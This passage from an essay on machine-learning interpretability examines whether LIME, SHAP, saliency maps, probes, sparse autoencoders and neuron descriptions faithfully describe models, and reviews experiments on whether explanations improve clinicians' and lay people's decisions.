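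The only readable models in that ranking are linear ones. On its 98 classification tasks, a tuned linear model scored 949 points, almost level with a tuned random forest at 962. The best foundation model scored 1,405. The ranking doesn't include an EBM, so we can't tell how much of the foundation model's lead a better readable model would remove.

### Images and language

Each column in a table usually means something on its own, as a patient's pulse does on the NEWS chart, but a single pixel doesn't. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and moving the camera slightly changes almost all of them without changing what the picture shows. A GAM could fit a curve for each number, but no sum of those curves would detect a cat in different places and poses. The approximation error is so large that more data can't help.

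Readable models can still be useful once a person or another model has turned the picture into meaningful measurements. A doctor might record the size and shape of a lump, and a short scoring system could then estimate the risk of cancer. But if a neural network makes the measurements, only the scoring step is readable, and a mistake in the measurements will carry over into the risk estimate.

Readable models can classify text but can't hold a conversation. A linear model that gives each word a weight can separate spam from ordinary email or complaints from praise, and a person can read its list of words. But it gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score, because they contain the same words. A table of which word most often follows the previous two is also readable and can generate text, but the text soon becomes incoherent. Extending the table to longer passages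 doesn't work, because most sequences of even ten words have never appeared before.

No interpretable model exists to compare with black boxes at summarising documents, answering questions or writing software, so the gain is being able to automate the task at all. An organisation can avoid the black box only by leaving the work to people or by limiting it to a simpler task, such as sorting messages into categories.

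### A comparison that could settle the question

For tabular data, a better experiment could use existing methods to compare the newest foundation models with several readable ones on the same inputs. It would report the difference in accuracy for each data set, sorted by noise. In large data sets, some cases have identical inputs, and the share of them with different outcomes shows how much error no model could avoid. This is a more direct estimate of noise than the best AUC. The test cases should come from later years or other places, and a separate part of the experiment should let people improve the inputs for both kinds of model.

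Researchers could also add noise themselves. Suppose that a black box is wrong on 5% of cases in a clean data set and a readable model on 10%. If the researchers flip a random fifth of the outcomes, the gap shrinks from five percentage points to three even before the models are retrained. Rudin's account implies that retraining both models on the noisy data should shrink it further, because the black box will have more trouble telling patterns from accidents. Repeating the test with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training cases would show how much data the black box needs to recover its lead.

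If the gap stayed near three points even with 1,000 cases, noise would be a weak reason to expect a readable model to match a black box, and the coupon data would look less like an exception. If the gap almost disappeared with the number of cases typical of hospital and court records, the accuracy of black boxes would give a funder little reason to pay for explanations of them on such data.

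## Whether explanations describe the model correctly

Giving up the black box means a real loss of accuracy on the coupon and wind-tunnel data, and on any task that involves writing language. People who keep it for its accuracy and want to understand it need faithful explanations, which describe what the model actually computes. Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful more directly than they can test a theory about patients or borrowers, because they can run the model as often as they like and compare its behaviour with the explanation.

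### How LIME and SHAP divide up a prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). To explain one patient's warning score, LIME makes many copies of the patient's record with some entries changed and runs the black box on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the black box's predictions, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the real record. The multipliers in that linear model are the explanation. The linear model only has to match the black box near this patient, so LIME can work even if the black box is far from linear overall.

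SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It gives the model the patient's values one input at a time, records how much each addition changes the prediction, and averages the changes over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is input i's share, n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The quantity v(S) is the prediction when the model is given the patient's values only for the inputs in S. The fraction is the chance that exactly the inputs in S come before i when all the inputs are put in random order.

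Suppose a black-box model predicts a patient's risk of deterioration from two warning signs, fast breathing and low blood pressure. It predicts a 10% risk for a patient with neither sign, 30% for one with fast breathing only, 20% for one with low blood pressure only, and 60% for one with both. To explain the 60%, SHAP starts from 10% and adds the signs in each possible order. If fast breathing comes first, it adds 20 points and low blood pressure then adds 30. If low blood pressure comes first, it adds 10 points and fast breathing then adds 40. SHAP averages each sign's contributions over the two orders, which gives 30 points for fast breathing and 20 for low blood pressure. Together these make up the 50 points between 10% and 60%.

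A much simpler model would give this patient the same shares. It starts at 10% and always adds 30 points for fast breathing and 20 for low blood pressure.

| Patient's signs | Black box | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Fast breathing only | 30% | 40% |
| Low blood pressure only | 20% | 30% |
| Both | 60% | 60% |

In the black box, the two signs together raise the prediction by 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects. SHAP splits this interaction equally between them, so a doctor who sees only the shares cannot tell that it exists. Based on the 20-point share, the doctor would expect correcting the patient's blood pressure to lower the prediction to 40%, but the black box would predict 30%. Some versions of SHAP report a separate term for each pair of inputs. This solves the problem here, but there are soon too many terms for people to read, as in a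 GAM with a term for every pair.

LIME's result for the same patient depends on how quickly it discounts altered records. If it weights all four combinations of signs equally, it also gives 30 and 20. If a record with one sign changed counts for a quarter as much as the real one, and a record with both changed for a sixteenth, the multipliers are 36 and 26. If the weights fall off even faster, the multipliers approach 40 and 30, which are the true effects of removing one sign from this patient. But those effects add up to 70 and there are only 50 points to divide, so no pair of numbers can both add up to the total and give the effect of removing each sign.

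Another difficulty is that SHAP cannot leave an input such as breathing rate blank, because every patient has one and the model needs a number for it. SHAP therefore fills in the missing inputs from other patients' records and averages the predictions. It can draw on all patients or only on those who resemble this one in the inputs already added. Suppose the model uses breathing rate per minute, and the table also contains an unused column with the rate per hour. If SHAP draws on all patients, it correctly gives the unused column no credit. If it draws only on similar patients, it gives that column half the credit, because the hourly rate determines the rate per minute. But drawing on all patients also produces impossible records, in which the two columns contradict each other, and the model's output on these may have little to do with its output on real patients.

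### Early failures and what followed

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested several ways of highlighting the pixels that mattered to an image classifier. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. This destroyed what the network had learned, so a faithful map should have changed. Plain gradient maps, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, barely did. The guided backpropagation maps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no trained model.

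Other researchers adopted the test, but in 2023 Binder and colleagues argued that randomising the layers nearest the output leaves much of the activity in earlier layers intact, so even a faithful map may look partly the same afterwards. The test can therefore identify methods whose maps don't depend on the model, but it can't reliably rank the others.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) compared how several attribution methods explain the same predictions. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and sometimes about whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. Most of the 25 practitioners interviewed for the study had seen such disagreements in their own work, and few had a principled way to resolve them.

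Disagreement doesn't prove that either method is wrong. Later in 2022, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju showed that eight popular methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, all fit a simple model to the black box. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the fit. That is why, in the example above, LIME can give 36 and SHAP 30 for the same sign when both calculations are correct. A hospital that showed either number to a doctor would have to explain what it measured, and software that only ranks the inputs by importance doesn't include that explanation.

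Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that for some questions about how a model behaves near a given case, a complete and linear attribution method can do no better than random guessing. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. It is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. SHAP is both complete and linear.

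For example, suppose a model's only input is a patient's pulse, and it predicts a risk of 10% at a normal pulse of 80 and 20% at the patient's pulse of 110. Any complete method with the normal pulse as its baseline must give the pulse a share of 10 points. The predicted risk might rise steadily between 80 and 110, or it might climb to 30% at a pulse of 100 and then fall. Slowing the patient's pulse a little would lower the prediction in the first case and raise it in the second. The share is 10 points in both cases, so it doesn't show which would happen.

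The theorems assume that the model could bend freely in this way and that the user knows nothing else about it. A user who knew that the predicted risk never falls as the pulse rises could work out the direction. The theorems also show only that this can happen, not how often it does in trained models. They don't cover LIME, because its multipliers need not add up to the prediction, but that is no evidence that LIME is right. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and running the model to answer it, which for this patient means entering a pulse of 105.

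### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

Theorems about the worst case don't establish how accurate explanations are on ordinary data. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested this by trying to rebuild models from explanations of them. They reasoned that if an explanation correctly describes how a model uses its inputs, it should let someone predict the model's output on new cases.

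One of the methods they tested is partial dependence. To find the effect of a pulse of 110, an analyst sets every patient's pulse to 110, leaves the rest of each record unchanged and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for other pulse values gives a curve for pulse, and the same procedure gives a curve for every other input. The analyst can then predict the model's output for a new patient by reading one value off each curve and adding the values up.

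For the black box with two warning signs, suppose that each sign is present in half of patients, independently of the other. The average prediction is 30%. Partial dependence adds or subtracts 15 points for breathing and 10 for blood pressure, which gives rebuilt predictions of 5%, 35%, 25% and 55% instead of 10%, 30%, 20% and 60%. The rebuilt model has an R² of 0.93, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 7% of the variance. Selbæk and Hammer proved that when inputs are independent, no sum of one-input curves fits the model better than partial dependence.

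The researchers ran the test on 13 real data sets with four kinds of black box: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. SHAP and LIME give separate numbers for each case, so the researchers averaged them over cases with similar input values to make curves. They also tested accumulated local effects (ALE), which builds each curve from small changes to real records to avoid impossible combinations of input values. The table shows the average R² on new cases before and after fitting one multiplier per curve to correct its height.

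| Method | Curves as they were | Curves rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

When the researchers shuffled the values along each curve, every method's R² fell below zero. The scores therefore depend on what the explanations contain.

Whether SHAP beats partial dependence depends on whether the inputs are correlated. SHAP was slightly worse on all five artificial data sets with independent inputs, by 0.005 on average. On the real data, where inputs are correlated, it was better on 12 of 13 data sets, by 0.096 on average. A likely reason is that partial dependence creates unrealistic records, such as a patient with a breathing rate of 30 whose other signs are all normal. A forest's predictions for such a record stay within the range it learned, while a neural network's can be badly wrong. When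 the correlation between inputs was 0.85, the partial dependence curves reproduced a forest's predictions with an R² of 0.905 but a neural network's with only 0.541. Selbæk and Hammer offer this explanation for the difference but did not test it.

Most of SHAP's lead disappears when the curves are rescaled, which suggests that partial dependence usually gets the shape of a curve right but its height wrong. Selbæk and Hammer estimate that leaving the curves unscaled lowers R² by only 1% to 2% at the correlations typical of real tabular data. That estimate comes from artificial data with mild correlations, but on their 13 real data sets, rescaling raised the R² of partial dependence from 0.702 to 0.805, a gain of about 15%. A doctor reading the original curves would not know how much to rescale them.

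Selbæk and Hammer also tested six measures that researchers use to judge explanations. They damaged explanations by adding noise to the curves or shuffling them, then counted how often each measure gave the undamaged version a better score. Their own measure was right 97% of the time. Faithfulness correlation, which changes groups of inputs and checks whether the prediction moves as the attributions imply, was right 98% of the time, and a measure of how stable an explanation is under small changes to the input was right 96% of the time.

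The other three measures did badly. Infidelity worked when the damage was noise, but it rated the intact curves above shuffled ones only 35% of the time. It responds mainly to the size of the effects, and shuffling keeps the sizes but attaches them to the wrong input values. Complexity and sparseness, which reward explanations that concentrate on a few inputs, were right about a third of the time, which is worse than chance. Random noise tends to exaggerate the effect of some input, and that makes an explanation look more concentrated. The damage was to curves, which may favour Selbæk and Hammer's own measure, but a measure that rates a shuffled explanation above the intact one is still faulty. Published comparisons that rely on these three scores may have picked the wrong methods.

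### What the rebuilt models imply for Rudin's argument

Selbæk and Hammer then compared the rebuilt models with the real outcomes, and concluded that their results count somewhat against Rudin. The black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a GAM fitted directly to the data and 0.895 for the model rebuilt from SHAP. On these figures, an organisation that chose the GAM would lose 0.017 of AUC. Selbæk and Hammer argue that if it kept the black box and explained it with SHAP instead, it would learn almost as much as from the GAM.

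The rebuilt model leaves out interactions, which none of its curves can convey. Selbæk and Hammer themselves attribute the gap between the black box and the best sum of curves to these interactions. So the explanation covers roughly the part of the black box that a GAM could have learned, and doesn't account for the extra 0.017 for which someone might keep the black box. A lender could use such curves for a general picture of its model, but they would be least accurate for applicants whose decisions depend on the interactions.

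The evidence is also thin for the decisions Rudin has in mind. Only eight of the 13 data sets have yes-or-no outcomes, so the AUC figures come from those eight. They include two sets of wine ratings and sets on spam, speech sounds and chemicals. The three medical sets have 270 to 768 patients each. The researchers dropped a well-known credit data set because most of its columns have only two values, which makes it hard to tell one curve-based method from another. That was reasonable for comparing explanations, but it removed the case closest to Rudin's argument. They also dropped a data set on which partial dependence failed so badly for one model that the failure dominated the averages. They acknowledge that this removed evidence as well as noise.

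The GAM in this study had no terms for pairs of inputs, unlike the EBM. In the larger TabArena results, the best black box beat the best EBM or linear model by a median of 0.006. A fairer test of Rudin's claim would compare the EBM with SHAP on credit and hospital records, with interactions included for both.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Attribution to inputs is of little use for a language model, because the same word can matter in many different ways. Researchers therefore look at the network's activations, and the simplest tool for this is a probe. To find out whether a model represents harmful intent, for example, they collect messages with and without it, record the activations in one layer as the model reads each message, and fit a logistic regression:

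P(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w gives each of them a weight, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. If the probe works on new messages, the activations contain information about harmful intent, but the network may not use it. To check, researchers can alter the activations along the direction w and see whether the model's answers change as expected.

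A probe can find only what someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without labels. It is a second network that turns h into a much longer list z, in which nearly all the entries are zero, and then rebuilds h from z:

z = ReLU(Wh + b), ĥ = Vz + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training chooses the matrices W and V and the constants b and c to make this quantity small:

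‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries of z at once. The entries of z are the features. This method produced the millions of features that Amodei cited from Claude 3 Sonnet.

Researchers can test the reconstruction by putting ĥ in place of h and letting the model continue. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a language model as poor at predicting the next word as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Many papers reported the rise in error on an ordinary scale, which made the damage look mild. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is far more serious than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in a model take the most computing power. On that evidence, the features left out much of what the network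 was computing.

Two results from early 2025 also cast doubt on the features' practical value. *AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tested how well different methods could detect a concept in a model's activations and steer the model's output towards it. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering. One of the best detection methods was to subtract the average activations without the concept from the average with it, which takes a few lines of code. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. The automatic labels used to pick a feature were part of the problem. Choosing the feature with labelled examples instead improved detection a great deal, though it still did not match the subtraction.

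In Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent, an ordinary probe, used as a simple baseline, beat the autoencoders. It was almost perfect, even on kinds of message it had not been trained on, where probes restricted to a few autoencoder features did noticeably worse. Latent Space, a technology podcast, reports that in commercial use, too, classifiers trained on raw activations sometimes beat autoencoder features at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and private data.

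These comparisons tested detection and steering, so an autoencoder could do worse on them and still describe the network more accurately. A probe could detect harmful intent perfectly without showing how the network arrived at it. But if the autoencoder's features were the units in which the network computes, it is odd that a handful of them predict the network's contents less well than a simple average does. Autoencoders still have one clear advantage in that they can suggest concepts nobody had thought to look for.

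### Whether the neurons were readable all along

Researchers turned to autoencoders because single neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. One famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons, which works because those concepts rarely occur together. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI start-up Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. His own earlier research had helped make superposition the standard view.

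Cammarata re-examined the image model InceptionV1. In the circuit that was the original example of superposition, a car detector seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons, for later layers to read back out. He found that no later neuron read that combination, and he knows of no second published example. The model's last layer had seemed almost unreadable, but when he retrained the model with a more modern architecture and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions did not mix unrelated things. They had one neuron for cars in general, while larger versions had several for different kinds of car.

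His numbers for language models are rougher. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main function. About 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, his project at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of a model's neurons. He thinks much of what looks like a mixture of functions arises when a neuron starts responding to things associated with what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

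The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to go uncounted. Cammarata admits this, calls the essay a working hypothesis and advises against reading much into a single score. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three critics' reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it greatly changed the field's prospects. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's are compatible, since a person could label every part of a machine without knowing how the parts work together. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter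 is still an open question.

Three weeks later, Goodfire responded to the charge of guesswork with measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token (a word or part of one) to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. For each token, switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some did have several unrelated roles.

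AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron studied, and a separate model used the descriptions to predict when the neurons would fire. It distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with activity simulated from the description. Where neurons fired strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could at most have repaired.

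This is much better evidence than a count of readable neurons, because a wrong description would fail the test. But it is not yet a full account. It is fairly easy to tell text that strongly activates a neuron from random text, and 95% accuracy can mislead when strong activation is rare. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of a thousand and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, then in 100,000 passages it will catch 95 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flag 4,995 others. Bushnaq's warning also applies, since a 2.9% rise in a strong model's error may represent a larger loss of ability than the figure suggests.

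The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 models, measuring how many neurons each must keep per token to limit the rise in its error to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew faster, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Reading descriptions of that many neurons, at one a second, would take 79 hours. In Goodfire's model, the share of neurons kept rises from about 8% to about 18% when the count includes an always-active expert that Goodfire had left alone.

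Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached conclusions closer to Cammarata's in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires in two unrelated contexts, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact.

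Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The residual stream is the shared list of numbers through which a model's layers pass results to one another. If she is right, researchers could read the separate steps of a computation and still have trouble following what passes between them.

All these results come from models whose weights are public. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading labs can tell whether the methods work on models with secret designs, though it seems reasonable to expect that some of the methods would.

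### What would count as a correct explanation

An explanation is correct if it makes a definite claim about the model, specifies which inputs the claim covers, and correctly predicts what the model does on new inputs of that kind. It must also predict what happens when someone changes the inputs or components it names, since otherwise it might describe something that merely accompanies the real cause. A damaged version of the explanation should do clearly worse on the same test. Because almost no explanation will be right every time, whoever produces it should report how often it fails and on which cases.

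Some methods already meet this standard for narrow claims. For example, rerunning a loan application with a different income shows whether that change reverses the decision. A probe that works on new messages supports the claim that the model's activations contain the information, and altering those activations can show whether the model uses it. The curves of a GAM meet the standard for the whole model, because the model calculates its predictions directly from them.

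SHAP's shares are correct as averages over the orders in which inputs can be added, but few doctors or borrowers would think to ask for those averages. For the patient with two warning signs, the shares don't correctly describe how the black box responds to changes. Across the 13 real data sets, curves made from the shares did not account for about a fifth of the variation in the models' predictions. That may be accurate enough for an engineer looking for an input that the model uses but shouldn't, but not for telling a patient which treatment would lower the predicted risk. Rerunning the model with each treatment would answer that question better.

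No method meets the standard for a whole language model. Neuron descriptions come nearest, and they pass demanding tests on single neurons that fire strongly, but nobody has yet combined them into an account that predicts what a large model will do across its ordinary uses. How much this matters depends on the claim a developer wants to make. A few well-tested components may be enough to show that a model processes one kind of prompt in a particular way. But an explanation meant to show that the model never deceives its users would have to hold on rare inputs that nobody has tried, where current tests provide the least evidence.

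## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

Hospitals that show staff explanations of a model's predictions hope the staff will make better decisions than they would with the predictions alone. Many experiments have instead compared explained predictions with no help, which mainly measures the value of the prediction. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives several examples. In one, people trying to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with an explained prediction. The model alone did better than either, at 87%.

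### Trust, understanding and correct decisions

Some studies measure whether people trust or understand a model, which is easier than measuring their decisions. But trust is useful only when the model is right. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, of whom 88% agreed that an AI system should explain its diagnosis. Half of them trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations.

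Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered a question, saw the AI's answer and then saw an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer made them more accurate but no more confident. The explanation then raised their average confidence rating from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy.

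Researchers can measure decisions properly only if they know what people thought before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the four possible results when a person and the AI disagree and one of them is right.

| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Person switches | Person does not switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on the AI | Incorrect self-reliance |
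| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

A good explanation would make people switch to the AI's answer more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. An explanation that makes them switch more often in both cases is merely persuasive.

### Experiments up to 2023

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the first, everyone who had the model's help saw the same apartments and the same predictions. The model used either two inputs or eight, and some people saw its multipliers while others saw only its output.

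People who saw the multipliers of the two-input model seemed to understand it better, since they were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box, although copying the model would have made both groups more accurate on ordinary apartments. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, and so set the price far too high. People who could see that multiplier corrected the price less than people who could not. Because the model was a readable one, this result raises doubts about replacing black boxes with readable models as well as about explaining them. However, it comes from lay people doing one kind of task.

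Bansal and colleagues noticed that earlier experiments had mostly used models much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people agree with the model would raise their scores. Their study, with 1,626 users, therefore used questions on which people and the model were about equally accurate. The participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the model 84%. Together they scored 89% when the model showed its confidence, and 88% when it also highlighted the words behind its prediction. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when an expert wrote them.

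Explanations tended to raise people's accuracy when the model was right and lower it when the model was wrong, although on the book reviews they helped in both cases. If a model is right 84% of the time, a gain of one percentage point on its correct predictions offsets a loss of about five points on its mistakes. An explanation can therefore leave average accuracy unchanged while making people considerably less accurate when the model is wrong.

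Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this danger in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure, using written case histories and chest X-rays. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas of the X-ray the model had used. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the table shows the change from that level in percentage points.

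| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by eleven points. The heat maps seemed to recover about two of those points, but the margin of error runs from a recovery of 7.2 points to a further loss of 2.7. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the maps clearly highlighted irrelevant things, such as the low bone density of patients over 80. Most of the loss remained even though clinicians had the evidence they needed to distrust the model.

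### Pooled results from 2026

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people chose between given answers. Effects were measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual scores vary. People who saw predictions with explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people who saw only the predictions by just 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). On Bansal's beer reviews, where the standard deviation was about five percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would be less than half a percentage point.

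Even that estimate may be too high. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, such as those that didn't describe how people were assigned to groups. In studies with a low risk, it was 0.05, which is not clearly different from zero. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The effect was 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe a change that would reverse the prediction.

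Haag's data show little sign that the small average hides a large benefit in some settings. When he removed five unusual results, the rest were quite similar, with an average of 0.10. The results of individual studies may seem to differ in large part because the studies are small. An experiment needs about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09, and Bansal and colleagues, whose study was large for the field, had about 100 per group.

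Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The improvement over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI explained itself. This is weaker evidence than Haag's for the value of explanations, because those experiments may also have differed from the others in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as an idea for future experiments.

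### Doctors and other specialists

Many of these experiments tested online workers with no special training, but studies of clinicians have also had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

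The most favourable result comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), in which specialists did realistic tasks using predictions with or without explanations. In the manufacturing task, explanations cut the median error rate to a fifth. The researchers had expected explanations to help because specialists could check them against their own knowledge. That is a plausible reason for the manufacturing result, but the neurosurgeons were also specialists and gained almost nothing.

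Some other favourable results are weaker evidence that explanations improve decisions. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians received only correct advice, so explanations could have raised their accuracy just by making them more likely to accept it.

Expertise seems to offer some protection against wrong AI advice. Xu and colleagues gave lay people and primary care doctors AI advice on skin conditions. The advice came with a confidence level alone or with similar images, heat maps or a plain-language explanation by a language model, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that lay people relied too much on the AI when they had such explanations, while experienced doctors were better at resisting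 wrong advice.

### Why explanations lend support to wrong answers

Part of the problem is that the prediction itself can mislead people. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

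An explanation could correct this only if it looked different when the prediction was wrong. Bayes' rule gives the exact condition:

odds of being right, given the explanation = odds before × P(explanation | right) / P(explanation | wrong)

Suppose a model is right 84% of the time. If its heat maps look equally sensible for right and wrong predictions, seeing one doesn't change the chance that the model is right, and a doctor who becomes more confident is making a mistake. Now suppose that strange-looking maps accompany 5% of the right predictions and 40% of the wrong ones. A strange map then lowers the chance that the model is right to about 40%, and the doctor has good reason to examine the patient again.

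Many explanations contain no such warning, because they present only the evidence for the predicted answer. If a review opens with praise but ends in disappointment, a model that wrongly labels it positive will highlight the praise, and a hurried reader may read no further. Highlighting the disappointment too would give the reader a reason to doubt the prediction. The Michigan heat maps did contain a warning, but clinicians had to notice the bone and realise what it meant.

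Written reasons can be even more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model. When they were wrong at first and the model was right, they switched 34% of the time if its answer had no supporting citation and 77% if it had one. When they were right at first and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time without a citation and 35% with one. The cited answers may have differed in other ways, and a citation supports an answer without explaining how the model computed it. Still, the physicians seem to have treated citations as evidence that the answer was correct. Overall, the model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, so its good advice helped them more than its bad advice hurt them.

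### Ways to reduce over-reliance, and their cost

One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the model's. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh's third experiment, people first priced all the apartments themselves, and those who later saw the multipliers corrected the model's mistakes as well as everyone else did. The drawback is that people have to do the whole task unaided, so the model can't save a doctor any of the time it takes to reach a diagnosis.

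Warnings are quicker to use than explanations. In the fourth experiment, some people saw a message that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their estimates were further from the model's inflated price, and seeing the multipliers no longer made those estimates significantly worse. But the researchers knew which apartments were unusual. A hospital would need a second model to detect unusual patients, and staff would lose time to its false alarms.

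Bansal and colleagues showed people the evidence for both answers whenever the model was unsure. People agreed with its uncertain predictions less often, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

Feedback might teach people when to trust a model. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 earlier studies, comparing people working with AI against the better of the two alone. When people got explanations but no feedback on the right answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they got both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.3, though the interval for that figure includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback at random, so the difference may have other causes. Bansal's participants learned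 the right answer after every question, and explanations still did not help them. In medicine, the right answer may not be known for months, if ever.

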